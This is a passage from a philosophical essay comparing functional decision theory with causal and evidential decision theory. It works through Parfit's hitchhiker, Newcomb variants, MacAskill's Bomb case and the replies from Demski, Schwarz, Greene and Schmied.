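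Derek Parfit argued against this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer move him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. So the value of a disposition doesn't automatically pass to the acts it produces.

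Unlike the man on the drug, Fiona is thinking clearly. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz draws a related distinction between deciding to one-box and being bound to do it. An agent who binds herself to one-box turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz accepts that a rational agent might end up one-boxing in this way, but he denies that she could rationally *decide* to. Gauthier and FDT's defenders need the stronger claim that someone who is free to take the $1,000 has good reason to leave it. Parfit's example doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that a separate argument is needed for it.

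By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. Greene notes that this view still supports keeping assurances, but not carrying out threats. The hitchhiker who pays the driver is better off than if she had never been willing to pay, because otherwise she would still be in the desert. But suppose a woman threatens to ruin both herself and a rival if he cheats, and he cheats anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so on Gauthier's later view she shouldn't. If the rival can foresee this, the threat won't deter him.

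### The point from which we judge a plan

Gauthier's original inference refers to "some earlier time" without saying which. Before the prediction, a plan to one-box has the higher expected utility, but afterwards a plan to two-box does. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) settles this by using the time when the agent made a resolution. But in the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after the predictor has made it, so she two-boxes because she had no chance to make a resolution beforehand.

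Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory (2010) relies on a hypothetical resolution instead. The agent follows the *comprehensive strategy*, an assignment of acts to all possible decision problems, that she would have bound herself to before she had any evidence. She ranks strategies by this formula:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *u*(*w*)

The sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, *u*(*w*) is the value of *w*, and *ic* stands for her initial probabilities. Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential link between the strategy and the world.

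Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, the theory advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. On the causal reading, a one-boxing strategy has value only if the prediction has not yet been made. Suppose the predictor acted at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent who sets aside all her evidence must estimate the probability that she is living before then. With the usual payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor, she should two-box if that probability is below about 0.001. Greene doubts that this probability has a definite value.

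Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory evaluates an act by the disposition behind it, and evaluates that disposition from a "critical point" in the agent's past, which can differ from one decision to another. Schwarz groups this theory with Meacham's and FDT because, under all three, an agent should deliberately choose what someone who had committed in advance to a good course of action would have done without deliberating.

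Greene treats decision theory as an experimental science whose experiments are thought experiments. An experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and observes the result. If she changes only the act in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she changes the theory that the agent follows, people with a one-boxing theory tend to get the $1 million. In the smoking lesion problem, neither change affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking. Greene excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes a theory by name, just as a drug trial would exclude patients who were poisoned for taking the drug.

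This approach supports one-boxing without impossible suppositions, but only where the agent's theory could have causally influenced the prediction. Greene says that if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. FDT has no such limit, so Fiona one-boxes even if someone worked out her function's output a century before her birth.

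| | What the theory evaluates | From which point |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier (1986) | A disposition or plan | An earlier time, left open |
| McClennen | A resolution the agent made | When she made it |
| Meacham | The strategy she would have bound herself to | Before she had any evidence |
| Fisher | The disposition behind the act | A critical point in her past |
| Greene | The decision theory she follows | When she could first adopt it |
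| FDT | The output of her decision function | Her model, before it rules out what she didn't observe |

### Bomb

MacAskill's case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* starts with the Bomb example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

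A commenter on the essay pointed out that FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, as anyone would. A visible bomb would then mean the predictor had made an error, and FDT would also recommend Right, because the prediction didn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrites the case to make this explicit, and replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

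Let *D* be the sum of money that the agent would consider as bad to lose as burning to death. The two policies for responding to a visible bomb have these expected costs:

- Taking Left: *D* divided by a trillion trillion
- Taking Right: almost exactly $100

Left is cheaper unless *D* is above $100 trillion trillion. If *D* were $10 million, FDT would recommend Left even if the predictor erred once in 200,000 cases, because the expected cost of the risk would be $50. An agent who thought no sum could make up for any risk of burning would take Right under FDT as well, but she also couldn't accept a tiny risk of fire to save $100 in ordinary life.

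Bomb is a counterexample to FDT if one accepts a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. In Bomb, taking Right costs the agent $100 and taking Left kills her, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right. Fiona takes Left because, as with the transparent boxes, she doesn't use what she sees to rule out the scenarios in which Left is empty. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

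FDT's defenders can't dismiss Bomb as an isolated case, because Fiona also breaks the principle when she leaves $1,000 in a transparent box and when she pays the driver after reaching the city. These are the cases where FDT is supposed to do better than both of its rivals.

### The price of a good policy

Replying to MacAskill, Abram Demski compares him to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was foolish. Someone who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it already implies a range of cases, and FDT's policy does best on average across them. In game theory terms, Fiona picks the best strategy for the whole game, while Carl requires a strategy that is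 also best from each point onward.

MacAskill objects that judging acts by earlier probabilities leads to absurd choices even without a predictor. Suppose a woman used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, avocado is the better choice. Demski correctly answers that her policy specifies a separate choice for each discovery she might make, so the best policy, judged in advance, is to eat whichever kind she turns out to prefer. Planning in advance and updating on the evidence give the same advice here, because nothing that happens if she prefers hummus depends on what she would have eaten if she had preferred avocado. In Bomb, however, the contents of Left depend on how the agent would respond to a bomb, even in the cases where there is no bomb.

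In July 2026 the defender who proposed pragmatic FDT translated Bomb into a more familiar setting. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. He loses money when a victim refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. He almost never attacks a company with a policy of refusing. If he misjudges such a company and attacks, it loses its data, even though the same policy protected it in every other case. The defender thinks such losses are normal in games and should not surprise us in Bomb.

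The comparison makes FDT's policy look sensible, but a real company also expects to meet other extortionists, so refusing now can prevent later attacks. Even Carl might refuse for that reason. MacAskill excluded this reason by making his agent the last person in the universe.

The gambling comparison has a similar weakness. A gambler bets before the dice fall, and if he loses, the bookmaker takes his money whether or not he consents. Fiona has to hand over her life after learning that she lost. A defender can correctly reply that the predictor was testing for exactly this willingness, which explains why the policy is valuable. MacAskill and Carl don't dispute the policy's value, but they deny that it gives Fiona a reason to take Left *now*, and the comparison with gambling doesn't supply one.

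Bentham's Bulldog restarted the argument in June 2026 with Bomb and a new case. In the new case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if she predicts that, thirty years after waking, the person will cut off their own leg even though doing so will gain them nothing. FDT recommends cutting off the leg as long as being awake is worth even slightly more than keeping it. Nearly everyone who loses a leg has had the benefit of being woken, so the harm doesn't fall on just a few unlucky people.

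The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. Yet many readers will think the hitchhiker should pay but the sleeper should keep her leg. The hitchhiker made a promise, and the driver has earned the money. FDT's reasoning doesn't depend on either fact, so the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay supports FDT less than it seems to.

### Who does better?

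Schwarz gives a simpler case, in which a blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and threatens only people she expects to pay. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, and is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, which Schwarz considers insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that both accept.

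The blackmailer has to be more reliable than this description suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. Fiona would pay the dollar if the blackmailer were only 99% accurate, like Newcomb's predictor. Suppose the blackmailer is wrong once in ten million cases, and consider ten million people of each kind.

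| | Number blackmailed | Loss for each victim | Average loss across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would refuse | 1 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 |
| People who would pay | 9,999,999 | $1 | About $1 |

Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do far better, but people who would refuse do better overall because they are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz accepts the overall comparison as a guide for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he points out that the engineer could get the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse the blackmailer under CDT, and twins who cared about each other would cooperate. He suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings in humans. This weakens the argument that we need FDT to explain why refusing and cooperating are useful, though it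 doesn't help a victim without any pride decide what to do.

Schwarz also questions whether a disposition to one-box is better overall. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he detected that she would two-box in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, people disposed to one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people disposed to two-box leave with $1,001,000.

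The demon is like the mind reader who pays people for being disposed to two-box, so which disposition is better again depends on which problem an agent is more likely to face, and Schwarz sees no reason to favor either. A commenter replied that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday cases of trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

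Calling Newcomb's Revenge unfair doesn't help an agent who chooses a whole policy, because her policy covers both problems, as it did with the mind reader. So Schwarz's argument refutes the claim that one-boxers do better whatever the world is like, but it doesn't settle whether an agent who has found the best policy for her own world should follow it in every case.

### Could she be the simulation?

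Another reply to Bomb is that the agent doesn't know what taking Left would do. If the predictor's simulation is conscious and sees a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb may be that simulation. If she is, nobody burns when she takes Left, and her choice *causes* the predictor to leave the real box empty, which saves the real agent $100. Because she is uncertain whether she is the simulation, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, and even Carl might take Left.

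How likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she would do. Suppose we count the simulation and the real agent equally whenever each sees a bomb. Someone who would take Left sees a simulated bomb every time but a real one only once in a trillion trillion cases. When she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, so Left is the better choice. Someone who would take Right nearly always sees both bombs, so she gives herself a 50% chance of being real. Left would then carry an even chance of burning to death, so she takes Right. In both cases, the agent's disposition supports the choice she already expects to make. An agent who expects to take Right can find a reason to switch only by comparing the two policies as wholes, which is the kind of reasoning the critics reject.

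Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the reply. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows that she is real. A defender might answer that an accurate simulation would reproduce this reasoning and also choose Right, and the predictor would then have planted a bomb. This answer is correct, but it appeals again to the value of the policy. The reply relied on the agent's doubt about whether she is real, which she no longer has.

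His second objection is that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care about saving someone else $100. A commenter on MacAskill's essay had developed this point in more detail. In updateless decision theory, an agent assigns values to whole histories of the world, without a marker for which person in them is "me", so she has to care about her copies as she cares about herself. A selfish person can instead reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, which will end anyway, but that taking Left kills her if she is real. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Both agreed that if she hadn't done so, it would be rational for her to take Right.

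### Separate standards for acts and plans

Perhaps we don't have to choose between judging acts and judging plans. MacAskill proposes "global expected utility theory", which applies one standard to everything we might evaluate. The right act, character, rule or disposition is the one that maximises expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational when an irrational act comes from a disposition that it was rational to have.

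A *criterion of rightness* tells us which acts are right, and a *decision procedure* is what a person should use to choose them. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but "checkmate your opponent" is poor advice for choosing a move, so she relies on rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out early. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the criterion with the procedure. They argue, for example, that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct. He replies that this supports FDT at most as a decision procedure, and that the best procedure depends on the world. He would hope that his daughter followed something else if, for instance, FDT's followers were burned at the stake.

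Demski answers that we can also evaluate "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". By the pluralist's own standard, the best output for an agent who sees a bomb is "Left". He also thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy picks the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this test because, in many of these problems, agents who follow them would choose to have FDT make their later decisions.

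The pluralist can reply that evaluations at different levels often conflict in other cases too. An honest person may tell the truth when a lie would have done more good, and we can still admire her honesty. But pluralism doesn't settle which box an agent should take when she knows that Left is the best output and Right is the best act. MacAskill would say that she should take Right, since she is choosing an act.

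Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses arguments for the opposite answer. The first step in these arguments is to evaluate actions and deliberative procedures separately, and the second is to defend following a beneficial procedure even when it leads the agent to choose against her present preferences. Such an argument could supply the step that Parfit's example showed to be missing, but it would have to explain why a clear-headed agent should keep using a procedure when she can see that it will kill her.

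### What is left if we drop the word "rational"?

In an article published nine days after Bentham's Bulldog's, Schmied tries to end the dispute by changing the vocabulary. Schmied recommends making a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who has made it refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver and takes Left. Schmied doesn't claim that these acts are rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would study how to make our future selves act irrationally for our own benefit.

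The great commitment differs from MacAskill's pluralism in one kind of counterfactual mugging. Suppose it was determined in advance that the coin would land tails. Once the agent knows that it landed tails, she gives heads no weight, whether she is judging acts or dispositions. On MacAskill's theory, there is therefore nothing good about a disposition to pay, but someone who made the great commitment before she knew the result will pay.

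Commitment theory also differs slightly from FDT in practice. By Carl's standards, a commitment he makes today has no value against a predictor who examined him yesterday, because it can't change her prediction. Schmied accepts this but thinks it hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough. Where it doesn't matter, Schmied and FDT's defenders recommend the same acts and disagree only about what to call them.

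Several other disagreements about Bomb concern facts, such as what the simulation saw and how often people meet trusting drivers and vengeful demons. It may also matter whether the other versions of the agent exist. Some of FDT's defenders say that by taking Left, she spares almost a trillion trillion other versions of herself the $100 cost of taking Right. If they are real and she cares about them, she is giving up one life to save about $100 trillion trillion. Schmied sees no reason in the story to think they exist. But the introduction to a later series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, argues that the full case for such theories needs metaphysical commitments of some kind, and that those commitments are true.

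Suppose both sides agree on all these facts, and that the agent is real, has no living copies and cares only about herself. Paul Christiano, whom Schmied quotes, thinks much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and FDT's defenders is semantic and comes from different views of what decision theory is for. The defender of pragmatic FDT similarly says that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct. This is a fair description of Schmied's disagreement with FDT, but not of MacAskill's. If everyone stopped using the word "rational", MacAskill would still tell the agent to pay the $100, and a consistent defender of FDT would still tell her to take the bomb.
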